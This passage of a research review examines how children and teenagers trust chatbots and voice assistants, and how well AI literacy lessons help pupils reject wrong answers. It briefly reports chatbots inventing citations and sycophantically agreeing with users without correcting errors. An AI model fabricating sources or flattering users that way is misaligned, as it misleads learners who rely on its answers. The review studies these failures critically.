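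Their ways of checking were less sound. Some looked answers up on Google, which is a real check, but others asked ChatGPT for its sources and trusted it more when it gave them a list of websites. An LLM can invent references as easily as other details, so the list is weak evidence until someone opens the pages.

### What children think is inside

Young children are unsure what kind of thing an AI system is. Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged three to six to describe a Google Assistant they had talked to. Most called it something like a device, a machine or a phone, and 17% called it a human or a girl. Many found that neither description fitted, and some called it "magic". Only three-year-olds thought it was alive, and all the six-year-olds thought it was an artefact. Most of the children believed it could think and remember, but fewer believed it had feelings. When they gave reasons,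 they often pointed out that it could hold a conversation.

Somewhat older children have theories about how such machines work. Festerling and Siraj (2020) interviewed children aged six to ten about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and their explanations included computer chips and hard disks. Some children reasoned that a machine can never be cleverer than its makers because people have to put their own intelligence into it. This is false, since chess programs have been beating their programmers for decades, although it sounds like a healthy limit on trust.

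Children also have ideas about where answers come from. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2024) found that nine- and ten-year-olds regard Google as a good way to gather information but know that the information comes from people. This is correct for a search engine, and it suggests that it is useful to ask who wrote any given result.

The same idea misleads children when they apply it to a chatbot. Brian, one of the teenagers who worked with Lee and colleagues, had heard that AI looks for information on the internet, and he thought it obviously did not generate its own. He also hoped it was not making things up about restaurants. He was partly right, since many chatbots can now search the web, but the model still composes the answer and can include claims that appear on no page. Another participant, Sam, thought ChatGPT would have been a great help some years earlier, when his family knew little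 about his grandfather's rare neural disorder. A search engine would find whatever pages exist on such a disease, but LLMs are least reliable on rare topics.

Dietz and colleagues (2023) showed children videos of someone telling two smart speakers different things. Adults assumed that the speakers, both connected to the internet, would share this information, but some children mistakenly assumed that each speaker knew only what it had been told, as a person would. A child who thinks this way might check one device's answer by asking another, and treat the same answer as independent confirmation.

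### Less mind, more authority

In *Honest machines?*, Hoehl and colleagues review research on children, robots and digital assistants. They find that social trust, the belief that a machine means well, falls with age, while epistemic trust, the readiness to accept what it says as information, rises. Young children are more likely than older children and adults to treat a machine as a being with intentions and feelings, which invites social trust.

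Two of the studies they cite show the second half of the pattern. Noles and colleagues (2015) found that five-year-olds and adults preferred a search engine to a person as a source of information, while younger children mostly turned to the person. Wang and colleagues (2019) found that adults preferred the internet to a teacher, while children preferred the teacher. The table above also fits the pattern, since the share of children who would take a schoolwork question to a chatbot first more than doubles between the youngest group and the oldest.

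The two changes may well be connected. Someone who thinks of a machine as a store of facts is less likely to wonder whether it is mistaken, joking or hiding a motive than someone who thinks of it as a kind of person. This is only a conjecture, but it matches what some teenagers say in the Chinese interviews described below.

The findings are more mixed than the summary suggests. Cohn and colleagues (2024) asked children aged seven to twelve and adults whether Alexa was like a real person, and between 30% and 40% of each group said yes. The children's share was slightly but not significantly higher. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) found that children were more likely than adults to go along with the judgements of a group of humanoid robots. In the 2025 American survey, stated trust in AI companions fell with age. Perhaps older teenagers trust machines more as sources of information and less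 as confidants, which would fit the review, but the survey did not compare the two.

Trusting a machine more than a person is also not necessarily overtrust, since a search engine is often a better source of facts than whoever is in the room. The most striking evidence of overtrust in the review comes from Robinette and colleagues (2016), who staged a fire alarm with smoke. Every adult participant followed an emergency guide robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly. But how adults behave when they think a building is on fire may not show how a teenager would treat a machine's answer to a history question.

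### Does it help to see AI as a tool?

Teachers often tell children that AI is only a tool, presumably so that they will believe it less readily, but pupils in Shanghai already see it that way and some still trust it. For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected usable questionnaires from 152 pupils at three schools, whose average age was just under 16, and interviewed 15 of them. The pupils used chatbots mainly for schoolwork and seldom for company. One objected to a question about whether the chatbot "tries its best" because the phrase made it sound too human, but still found AI rational, stable and trustworthy. Another said that if she were unsure of her answer to a multiple-choice question and the chatbot gave a different one, she would definitely believe the chatbot.

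These pupils trusted the chatbot partly because it was a machine. Seeing its errors had not changed their minds much. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but few had given up on chatbots, and many blamed the way they had worded their questions.

The pupils averaged about 36 on a trust questionnaire scored from 12 to 60. That is the midpoint, so it does not support Qiu and colleagues' description of the pupils' trust as relatively high. The questionnaire had twelve statements, such as "I believe that chatbots will act in my best interest", each rated from 1 to 5. Boys averaged 39 and girls 35. A pupil can evidently give middling answers about chatbots in general and still expect to defer to one on a particular question.

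The researchers also expected pupils with more AI literacy to trust chatbots more, but the correlation was 0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. This doesn't rule out an effect of knowledge, because the literacy scale relied on pupils' ratings of themselves, with statements like "I believe I can master the knowledge and skills related to AI". In the interviews, most pupils said they understood AI fairly well but could not explain how it works. A total trust score also cannot show whether trust rose on some questions and fell on others.

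By contrast, an experiment by Van Straten and colleagues (2023), which Hoehl and colleagues cite, found that children aged eight to ten trusted a robot less and felt less close to it when it was open about being a machine, about what it could do and about lacking a human mind. A weaker tendency to see the robot as human-like helped to explain both effects. The experiment does not show whether these children would have been any better at telling the robot's right answers from its wrong ones.

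Seeing AI as a tool probably does more to stop children confiding in a chatbot than to stop them believing it. Confiding is a concern, and Common Sense Media found that 11% of young AI users sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do, rising to 25% among those who have discussed their feelings with it. Whether children check a chatbot's facts depends a lot on which tool they compare it to. People rarely check a calculator's answers, so a child who thinks of a chatbot as similar has little reason to check its answers either.

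### Smart speakers then, chatbots now

Some children probably gave the answers adults would like to hear. In the 2026 American survey, 77% of AI users and 65% of daily users agreed that they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI. Their parents had agreed to let them take part, and nobody checked their answers by watching them do homework. Herbert and colleagues similarly warn that Australian children may have understated their use of AI companions because of how it looks.

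Researchers can misread a child's frank answer if they don't ask for the reason behind it. Oh and colleagues (2025) asked children whether it would be all right to put Alexa in the cold or throw it in a box. Children said no, and when asked why, many of their reasons had to do with money and usefulness. One child compared it to buying a house and smashing it. Without the follow-up question, the children's answers could have been taken for sympathy.

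The samples limit comparison between countries, and differences of a few percentage points mean very little. Common Sense Media used a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, but only about 4% of the people originally approached took part, counting every stage of recruitment. The Australian children were recruited through parents who had volunteered for online surveys. The Shanghai researchers used schools where they had contacts, in a city where AI is unusually widespread.

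The age of the research is a bigger difficulty. Much of what psychologists know about young children's beliefs comes from voice assistants of around 2020, which mostly gave short answers and often misheard. Children who thought that Google's assistant could think often cited its ability to converse, and today's chatbots converse far better. Six-year-olds today might therefore be less certain that a chatbot is an artefact than Xu and Warschauer's six-year-olds were about a voice assistant, or growing up with chatbots might make them more certain. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) still lists when and why young children trust AI among the questions for future research.

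The reversal with age is hard to interpret for the same reason. The adults in those studies grew up without talking machines, so some of what looks like development may be a difference between generations. Hoehl and colleagues recommend following children of several ages over the same years, which would separate the two. A nine-year-old in the 2026 American survey was about three in 2020, the age at which some children in Xu and Warschauer's study thought a speaker was alive. A single survey cannot show whether that child once thought so too and, if so, what changed his or her mind.

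## How pupils handle wrong or weak chatbot answers without instruction

To find out what pupils do when a chatbot's answer is poor, researchers have to set a real task, know which answers are good, and record which ones the pupils accept. Surveys cannot show this. Only a few small studies have tested school pupils this way.

### Six science problems

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) observed 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 at four schools in south-western France. Each pupil had a laptop with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, and an hour to work on six science problems. Each problem was on paper, with a short text, a picture and a suggested prompt to type into the chatbot. Some prompts gave the problem's goal and context. Others were vague or left out context, so that the chatbot would tend to give a generic or incomplete answer. *Teaching Students to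 Question the Machine* (2026), about a later French workshop that reused these tasks, calls the two kinds of prompt well-specified and underspecified.

Pupils first judged the suggested prompt, then used it or wrote their own. They could ask as many questions as they liked, and they rated each answer from 1 to 3. At the end they explained the solution in up to three sentences of their own. The researchers classed the chatbot's answers as high-level if they explained a mechanism or otherwise helped with understanding, and as low-level if they were vague, isolated or circular. The study is therefore mostly about weak answers, which are not necessarily false.

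Pupils could hardly tell well-specified prompts from underspecified ones. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.19, too close to zero to rule out guessing. Well-specified prompts produced a high-level answer 84% of the time, compared with 31% for underspecified prompts and 39% for the pupils' own. When pupils judged a suggested prompt to be bad, they still used it about three-quarters of the time. Their opinion of a prompt had little to do with whether they relied on it, and copying a sentence from a sheet is less work than writing a better one.

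The pupils seemed no better at judging answers. They rated 76% of high-level answers and 71% of low-level ones as useful, and d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, averaged 0.07. But the scoring may make them look worse than they were. The researchers counted ratings of both 2 and 3 as "useful", even though a 2 meant that the answer gave general or incomplete information, which is a fair description of a low-level answer. A pupil who gave every high-level answer a 3 and every low-level one a 2 would have judged perfectly, yet this method would show no discrimination. The researchers say that pupils often gave low-level answers high ratings, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole result.

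Pupils sent ChatGPT 400 questions for 378 attempted problems, so they nearly always asked once and stopped. Only 14 pupils asked follow-up questions. They asked 22 in all, seven of them after an underspecified prompt. The paper reports that pupils followed up 31.8% of the answers they had recognised as weak, but seven out of 22 is also 31.8%, so the figure may be a mistake. Pupils had about ten minutes per problem, so some may have wanted to move on.

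On average, pupils solved 51% of the problems, where solving one meant giving an accurate, clear and reasonably deep explanation. Abdelghani and colleagues call this chance level, but pupils could not get half of their written explanations right by guessing. The study also had no group without ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the chatbot helped. Pupils did better when they received more high-level answers and when they followed up on low-level ones.

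Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging both prompts and answers. The correlation for prompts was fairly strong, at −0.49. Pupils who felt confident about the topic beforehand were also worse at judging answers. Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject did not protect pupils, but they measured confidence and did not test knowledge. Correlations among 63 pupils also cannot show that enthusiasm causes poor judgement, since pupils may be enthusiastic because they don't notice weak answers.

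Enthusiasm for chatbots also has a benefit when their answers are right, which a study of weak answers will miss. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if general trust mostly makes people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong.

### A robot that argued for wrong answers

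*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) reports a Swedish experiment in which 40 high-school students each discussed eight true-or-false statements with a talking robot that had a human-like face. The statements were about electric circuits, which the students had covered in class. For each statement, the student gave a first answer, the robot gave its own answer with four arguments, and the student then gave a final answer. The robot was right on six statements and plainly wrong on two, and it never told students which.

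The published counts give the following results:

| | Robot right (240 answers) | Robot wrong (80 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Student right at first | 146 (61%) | 45 (56%) |
| Student right after the robot's arguments | 229 (95%) | 11 (14%) |

Overall, the robot helped students improve from 60% correct to 75%. Copying its answer every time would also have given them 75%, so as a group they gained no extra accuracy by thinking about its arguments.

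When the teenagers disagreed with the robot, they gave way 88% of the time if it was right and 76% of the time if it was wrong. The formulas used earlier give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.9. The adults pooled by Berger and colleagues had a similarly poor d′ but were biased towards rejecting advice. The situations differ in many ways, and a robot that argues with a teenager face to face probably exerts more pressure than a prediction on a screen. The robot's two wrong answers were on the easiest statements, which should have made them easier to resist.

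Afterwards, the students estimated that the robot had been right 78% of the time, close to the true figure of 75%, but they still could not tell which answers to reject.

Students who used LLMs more than average deferred more often to the robot's wrong answers. The researchers checked many traits, so this result may be due to chance, and a study of older learners, described below, points in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues found low reliance overall in 315 conversations that 182 American college students had with ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in 2023. Students who got little out of the chatbot at first often kept using it in the same unproductive way. However, ChatGPT was new to many of them, and pupils today have had years to get used to it.

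### Why errors get through

Learners can miss a chatbot's errors even when they have the means and a reason to catch them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants were college students and adults. They had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, and could earn a small bonus by reporting them. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the lower scores suggest that most did not notice.

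Many participants checked an answer only if it contradicted something they already knew. That works for experts, but beginners know little that an answer could contradict. *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) describes the same difficulty among 20 physics students using recent models. Those who had at least partly solved the problem themselves could examine the chatbot's physics and mathematics. The 12 who had not reached a consistent result had trouble even following the mathematics.

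Asking a chatbot more questions does not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. In a school laboratory session described in *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), one group asked ChatGPT several questions to check its explanation of a floating styrofoam particle. They knew almost nothing about the physics of sound, and the conversation led them to a wrong explanation. Telling the chatbot that it is wrong may not help either. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), it may repeat the error, or apologise and agree without correcting anything.

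Some children test a chatbot before relying on it. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) gave 63 American schoolchildren a chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, shoes and dinosaurs. Some of the children began by asking questions they could already answer. This is a good instinct, but such questions test the chatbot on familiar facts that LLMs rarely get wrong.

Checking also takes time and usually turns up no error. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a pupil who looks up ten answers will find one error on average, and the other nine searches will seem wasted. Pupils in a hurry may not read the answer properly. FutureEd describes data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, where high-school students' average time on word problems fell by 31% between ChatGPT's launch and late 2025. Time on graphing problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, stayed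 about the same. In middle school, time on word problems fell by only 9%. The data don't show what students had open in other windows, but copying is the obvious explanation, and students who copy an answer without reading it cannot spot its mistakes.

Fluent wording makes wrong answers harder to doubt. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions* (2023) suggests that any plausible answer sounds correct to students who do not know the right one. In an American experiment, 308 adults saw hard yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time. Adding a paragraph of explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78% when the chatbot was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong.

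A good explanation can also leave pupils thinking they understand more than they do, so they see no reason to check. In the French study, pupils who described themselves as better at regulating their own learning were somewhat better at judging prompts. Pupils cannot easily correct themselves by looking at how well their work is going. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* describes an experiment in which Turkish high-school students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without it, but then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic.

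### Chatbots that admit doubt

If pupils lack the knowledge to spot an error, the chatbot could warn them when it is unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", but only 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedging in AI answers affects people's decisions. They gave American adults eight yes-or-no questions, with AI answers that were right on four and wrong on four. One group saw only answers without hedges. In two other groups, some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but…"). The d′ values below are calculated from the reported acceptance rates.

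| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones. The first-person hedge barely changed the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the general hedge seems to have made it worse.

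The comparison between groups is more favourable. People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, against 64% of those who saw only plain answers, and did no worse where the AI was right. Even when wrong answers had no hedge, they accepted only 56% of them, compared with 67% in the plain group. They also searched the internet more often when an answer was hedged, so the hedge may have worked by getting them to check. The split into right and wrong answers was exploratory, with wide margins of error. People who had no AI did about as well as the best group, at 74%, which is not surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

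A chatbot that hedges every answer doesn't help learners work out which ones to check. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such a chatbot with learners in science and mathematics. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and some learners used the chatbot less, so they would miss right answers too. Ozturk and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that design affects how well users calibrate their trust, but the drop in wrong answers isn't enough to show this, because learners who were simply more suspicious of every answer would also accept fewer wrong ones. The experiment also tested shorter replies, which made learners better at spotting errors based on faulty logic.

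The Swedish experiment found that school pupils were less likely to accept a robot's correct answers when it hedged. On four of the statements where the robot was right, pupils who disagreed with it switched to its answer 94% of the time if it sounded certain and 71% if it sounded unsure. The researchers never varied its certainty when it was wrong, so they could not observe whether hedging helps pupils reject wrong answers.

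A chatbot's expressions of doubt should help more if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate LLMs are, but can better tell right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflects the model's uncertainty. This requires the model's uncertainty to match, at least roughly, how likely it is to be wrong.

Students can learn from an AI system despite a general warning at the start that it makes mistakes. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told students that an AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. In a randomised trial with 165 students, those who discussed physics misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher afterwards than a control group that had discussed the history of physics. The trial does not show whether the warning itself made any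 difference.

### Links to sources

Showing sources has worked somewhat better than hedging. In the experiment with 308 adults, adding three links to an answer with no explanation raised agreement from 67% to 73% when the answer was right and lowered it from 78% to 68% when it was wrong. The changes were smaller when the answer already had an explanation, as most chatbot answers do. Agreement then rose from 78% to 80% for right answers and fell from 83% to 77% for wrong ones. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of discovering that an answer was wrong. But people opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and no more often when the answer was wrong.

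Sohn (2025) cites research finding that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations do not support the answer, and that a citation can raise trust even when it is irrelevant. A list of websites similarly reassured the teenagers who worked with Lee and colleagues. Reading the sources without the chatbot's commentary may be safer. Si (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that people relied too much on an LLM's explanations when these were wrong, and that showing explanations alongside search results was no better than showing search results alone.

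Hedges and links might work better together, because a hedge that led people to check a good source could help even if it didn't identify the wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI's answers came with links, and 11 of the 186 people who saw hedges said the AI's uncertainty had led them to check those links. But people in the first-person group did not click on links more often when an answer was hedged.

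## Controlled classroom studies of AI literacy lessons

Pupils without instruction accept many weak and wrong answers from chatbots, so schools have good reason to teach them to be more careful. A fair test of such a lesson compares pupils who had it with pupils who did not, and gives both groups a mix of good and bad answers. Very few studies of school pupils meet both conditions. The two that come closest, from Estonia and France, seem at first to disagree.

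### A four-minute text in Estonia

The Estonian lesson was a text that students took about four minutes to read. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 18- and 19-year-olds from ten schools to two groups. Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. One group also read that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and that it can invent facts, reflect social prejudices and get even simple maths and logic wrong, all in the same confident tone. This group's text included screenshots of real mistakes and ended by advising students to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

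All the students then tried eight puzzles from a maths competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's reasoning and answer, which was right on four puzzles and wrong on four. Students who accepted the answer went on to the next puzzle, and those who rejected it chose one of four other answers.

| | Introduction only (17 students) | Introduction and lesson (19 students) |
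|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (undertrust) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overtrust) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Students who read the lesson rejected nearly twice as many right answers, a significant difference. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference was not significant. Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′ or c, so the values in the table come from putting their averages into the formulas given earlier. These values suggest that the lesson made students more reluctant to accept answers and worse at telling right from wrong. Students who read the lesson accepted 63% of the right answers. If they had only become more cautious, they would have accepted about 35% of the wrong ones, rather than the 49% they did accept.

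With only 36 students, these results are very imprecise. The published averages and their spread are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in overtrust to a 13-point rise. The drop in d′ could also be chance, even if every decision is generously counted as independent evidence, and a gain in d′ of up to about 0.25 remains possible. The trial therefore cannot rule out a useful effect, and the paper's title claims too much. Puppart and Aru ask for larger studies but add that any effect would probably not be large, which 36 students can't show either. They also excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. Because this removed hasty readers from only one group, it may have made the lesson look better than it was.

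The test may exaggerate undertrust, because students who preferred to solve the puzzle alone had to say they would not use ChatGPT's answer. The researchers then removed that answer from the options, so when ChatGPT was right, students who had said no could not choose the correct answer. The lesson had ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking, and a student who followed it by solving the puzzle alone would have counted as distrusting ChatGPT.

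Even when students rightly rejected a wrong answer, they usually didn't find the correct one. They picked it only 22 of the 69 times, not far above what guessing among four options would give. They also missed some obvious errors. In one puzzle about weights, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer.

Students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and those who spent longer on its right answers also accepted fewer. Puppart and Aru take the first result as a sign that overtrust comes from quick thinking, but the two results together don't show that students who took longer judged the answers better.

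### A two-hour workshop in France

A longer lesson seems to have done better in France. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc and colleagues reused the science problems from the earlier French study, each with a suggested prompt, either well-specified or underspecified. The 116 pupils, aged 13 to 15, worked on six problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Two days before, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop.

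The workshop leaders explained how LLMs generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. The class discussed common faults in LLM answers, and pupils then practised in small groups on topics unrelated to the later test. Each group got a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether it would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried the prompt, judged the answer, and rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question if needed.

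| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Discrimination between prompts (d′) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.62 | −0.35 |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The d′ and c values again come from the group averages. Clerc and colleagues instead calculated d′ for each pupil and got averages of 0.28 without the workshop and 0.53 with it, a difference that was not significant. Workshop pupils accepted significantly fewer underspecified prompts and only slightly fewer well-specified ones, so they seem to have been more selective. But a direct test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently was not significant either.

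Pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers provide better evidence of selectivity. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it followed a well-specified prompt, and this gap was significantly wider among workshop pupils. The analysis covers only prompts that pupils had accepted, and it uses the type of prompt as a proxy for the quality of the answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. This is a reasonable approximation because underspecified prompts reliably produced poorer answers.

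Workshop pupils also seem to have benefited more from rejecting a prompt. Pupils in the comparison group scored about four points out of 20 lower on problems where they had replaced a well-specified prompt than on those where they had kept it, presumably because they left out something important. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. Among workshop pupils who accepted underspecified prompts, but not among their counterparts in the comparison group, those who asked more follow-up questions wrote better final answers.

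The difference in final scores was significant but small, and both groups got only a little over half marks. Pupils still had the chatbot while they worked, so the scores do not show that they learned more science. The comparison group had no alternative lesson, so spending two hours on chatbots, whatever the content, might have had some of the same effect.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so this was a quasi-experiment, and they had no measure of the pupils' prior ability in science. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who took part in the workshop, missed the test. Clerc and colleagues attribute this to end-of-year scheduling. But if the less committed pupils were the ones who missed it, the remaining workshop group would have done better even without the lesson. The statistical tests allow for repeated answers from the same pupil but apparently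 not for similarities between pupils in the same class, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

To protect pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so the figures on follow-up questions come from what pupils entered in an online questionnaire. Pupils who had just spent two hours learning to ask follow-up questions may have been more likely to report asking them. The rise from 28% to 59% is probably too large to be explained by reporting alone, but nobody can check this without the conversations.

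### Where the extra rejections fell

Both lessons made pupils similarly more reluctant to accept things, with c rising by 0.36 in Estonia and 0.27 in France. The extra rejections were mostly of right answers in Estonia and of poor prompts in France.

Part of this contrast may be due to chance. The Estonian data, read most optimistically, are consistent with a gain in d′ about as large as the French pupils seem to have made, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Also, one study measured discrimination between answers and the other between prompts.

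If the contrast is real, the difference in tasks is one likely reason. Pupils can tell that a prompt leaves something out by comparing it with the exercise sheet, without knowing the science. To tell that an answer to a puzzle is wrong, students usually have to follow the reasoning line by line or solve the puzzle themselves. A lesson that makes pupils check more carefully will improve their judgement only on tasks where careful checking is enough to find the error.

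The content of the Estonian warning may also have mattered. Students were told that ChatGPT gets maths and logic wrong, and the test consisted of maths and logic puzzles. Students who remembered the warning had reason to doubt all eight answers, but it didn't help them identify the four wrong ones. The warning was fair for the 2024 model used in the experiment but is now out of date, because later models make far fewer mistakes on such puzzles.

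The French pupils could also act on their doubts by rewriting the prompt or questioning the chatbot further, and they had practised both. The Estonian students were tested on a screenshot and had to choose yes or no. They couldn't follow the advice to ask ChatGPT again, and the screenshot already showed the reasoning. If they were unsure, they could only try to solve the puzzle themselves or reject the answer. Students who rejected a right answer always lost the point, while a French pupil who rejected a good prompt could write another good one.

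The studies differed in other ways too. One lesson was four minutes of reading and the other was two hours with a class, and the Estonian students were several years older. Two studies are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

### One lesson and two kinds of checking

A lesson in the United States improved students' checking on one task but much less on another, even though the same students did both. Li, Liu and colleagues (*I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*) taught high-school students about hallucinations for two and a half hours during a summer course in 2025. Of the 30 students, 19 took part in the research. The lesson covered when a model's training text ends, how the model picks its next word, sycophancy, chatbots that search the web, and checking against other sources.

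Before and after the lesson, students answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. They also had to find ten links to support one side of a debate. A chatbot without web access was available for both tasks, and students could use any other tool.

Before the lesson, eight or nine students (the paper gives both figures) accepted a chatbot's answer on current events without checking it, and only one did afterwards. The number of students with perfect scores rose from 10 to 18, though the second round had two questions instead of four. On the debate task, most students worked much as they had before. The number who handed in at least one link to a source that did not exist fell from seven to four. Three of those four had checked their facts on the current-events questions the same day.

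The students understood false citations at least as well as they understood the limit on a model's information about recent events, but they did less about them, so lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. After the lesson, 18 of the 19 students could describe how a model produces false citations by picking likely words, and 16 could describe the limit on recent information. Knowledge was also a poor predictor of what students did before the lesson. All 19 agreed that LLMs can be wrong, but the only one who already knew about the cut-off date accepted the chatbot's answers unchecked, while 11 of the 18 who did not know about it used another source.

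Li and colleagues think effort explains much of it. Typing a question into a search engine takes no more work than typing it into a chatbot, but opening ten links is tedious. Feedback probably mattered too. The teachers went over the answers to the first current-events questions, so students found out that the chatbot had misled them, but nobody told them that their links were broken. Four students said they switched to a search engine because the chatbot had misled them. "Last time, LLM lied to me," one wrote.

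Students who have just lost marks by trusting a chatbot may check the next answer without any teaching, which weakens the case for the lesson itself. Li and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of losing marks. They also chose questions that the chatbot was likely to get wrong, and 71% of the answers it gave were wrong. A student who stopped using chatbots altogether would have scored full marks. However, the students did not become suspicious of everything, because many still used chatbots to find links.

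The students also checked a larger share of the answers in which the chatbot mentioned its limits or advised them to look elsewhere (six of ten) than of those it gave without reservation (three of 16). The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the experiments on hedging, in which adults searched more often after a hedged answer.

### Practising prompts

If practice changes behaviour, pupils could practise with a chatbot and have their work marked. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an online module that does this. Pupils imagine, for example, that they have a quiz tomorrow, and write a prompt to help them prepare. They read the chatbot's answer, then a second AI system grades the prompt and explains the grade. The module has three such exercises, in biology, geography and maths.

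The first trial collected usable data from 111 pupils in six secondary-school classes in East Asia. The share who included any background in their prompt, such as what they already knew, rose significantly, but only from 4% on the first exercise to 11% on the third. The prompts did not become more relevant, more concise or clearer in purpose, though most pupils already did well on these. On a multiple-choice test, pupils averaged 4.4 out of 6 both before and after the lessons. They could usually recognise a good prompt, so the test left little room for improvement, but writing a good prompt was harder.

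The automatic grader may have held some of them back. It agreed with human graders 92% of the time, but it sometimes marked prompts as too long because they contained background, which the lesson was meant to encourage.

Pupils' confidence in using AI to help them learn rose by about 10%. Xiao and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but they did not measure whether pupils noticed wrong answers. A pupil who becomes more confident with a chatbot but no better at checking its answers could easily trust it too much. The trial also had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that the module caused even the small change in prompts.

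### Explaining or practising

None of these studies assigned some pupils to explanation and others to practice, so they don't show which works better. The Estonian text was nearly all explanation, and pupils didn't practise the tips it gave. The French workshop combined explanation and practice. Clerc and colleagues suspect that it helped pupils act on their doubts about a prompt more than it helped them recognise a poor one. This is plausible, because in the earlier French study pupils who thought a prompt was bad used it anyway about three-quarters of the time. Such pupils would gain little from understanding LLMs better but might gain a lot from a habit of rewriting prompts.

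A short explanation can work. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both overtrust and undertrust. The participants were university students using a simulated AI system, which may be easier to judge than a chatbot that writes fluent explanations.

The kind of explanation probably matters more than the amount. An LLM predicts the next word whether its answer is right or wrong, so knowing this does not help a pupil decide which answers to doubt. It is more useful to know that a model without web access has no information about last week's events, because pupils can then doubt its answers to questions about recent news. An explanation in the American lesson led one student to choose between models by how recent their training text was, which is a small example of calibrated trust.

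Studies of adults have had similar results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who acted out the training of an LLM scored higher on a questionnaire about AI than a control group, but trust fell in both groups. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, instead taught Australian adults which health questions are riskier to put to ChatGPT. People who watched an animation were less inclined to ask the riskier questions than people who saw still images (an average of 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69). The study measured only intentions, not what participants later asked, but the lesson at least encouraged doubt about particular questions.

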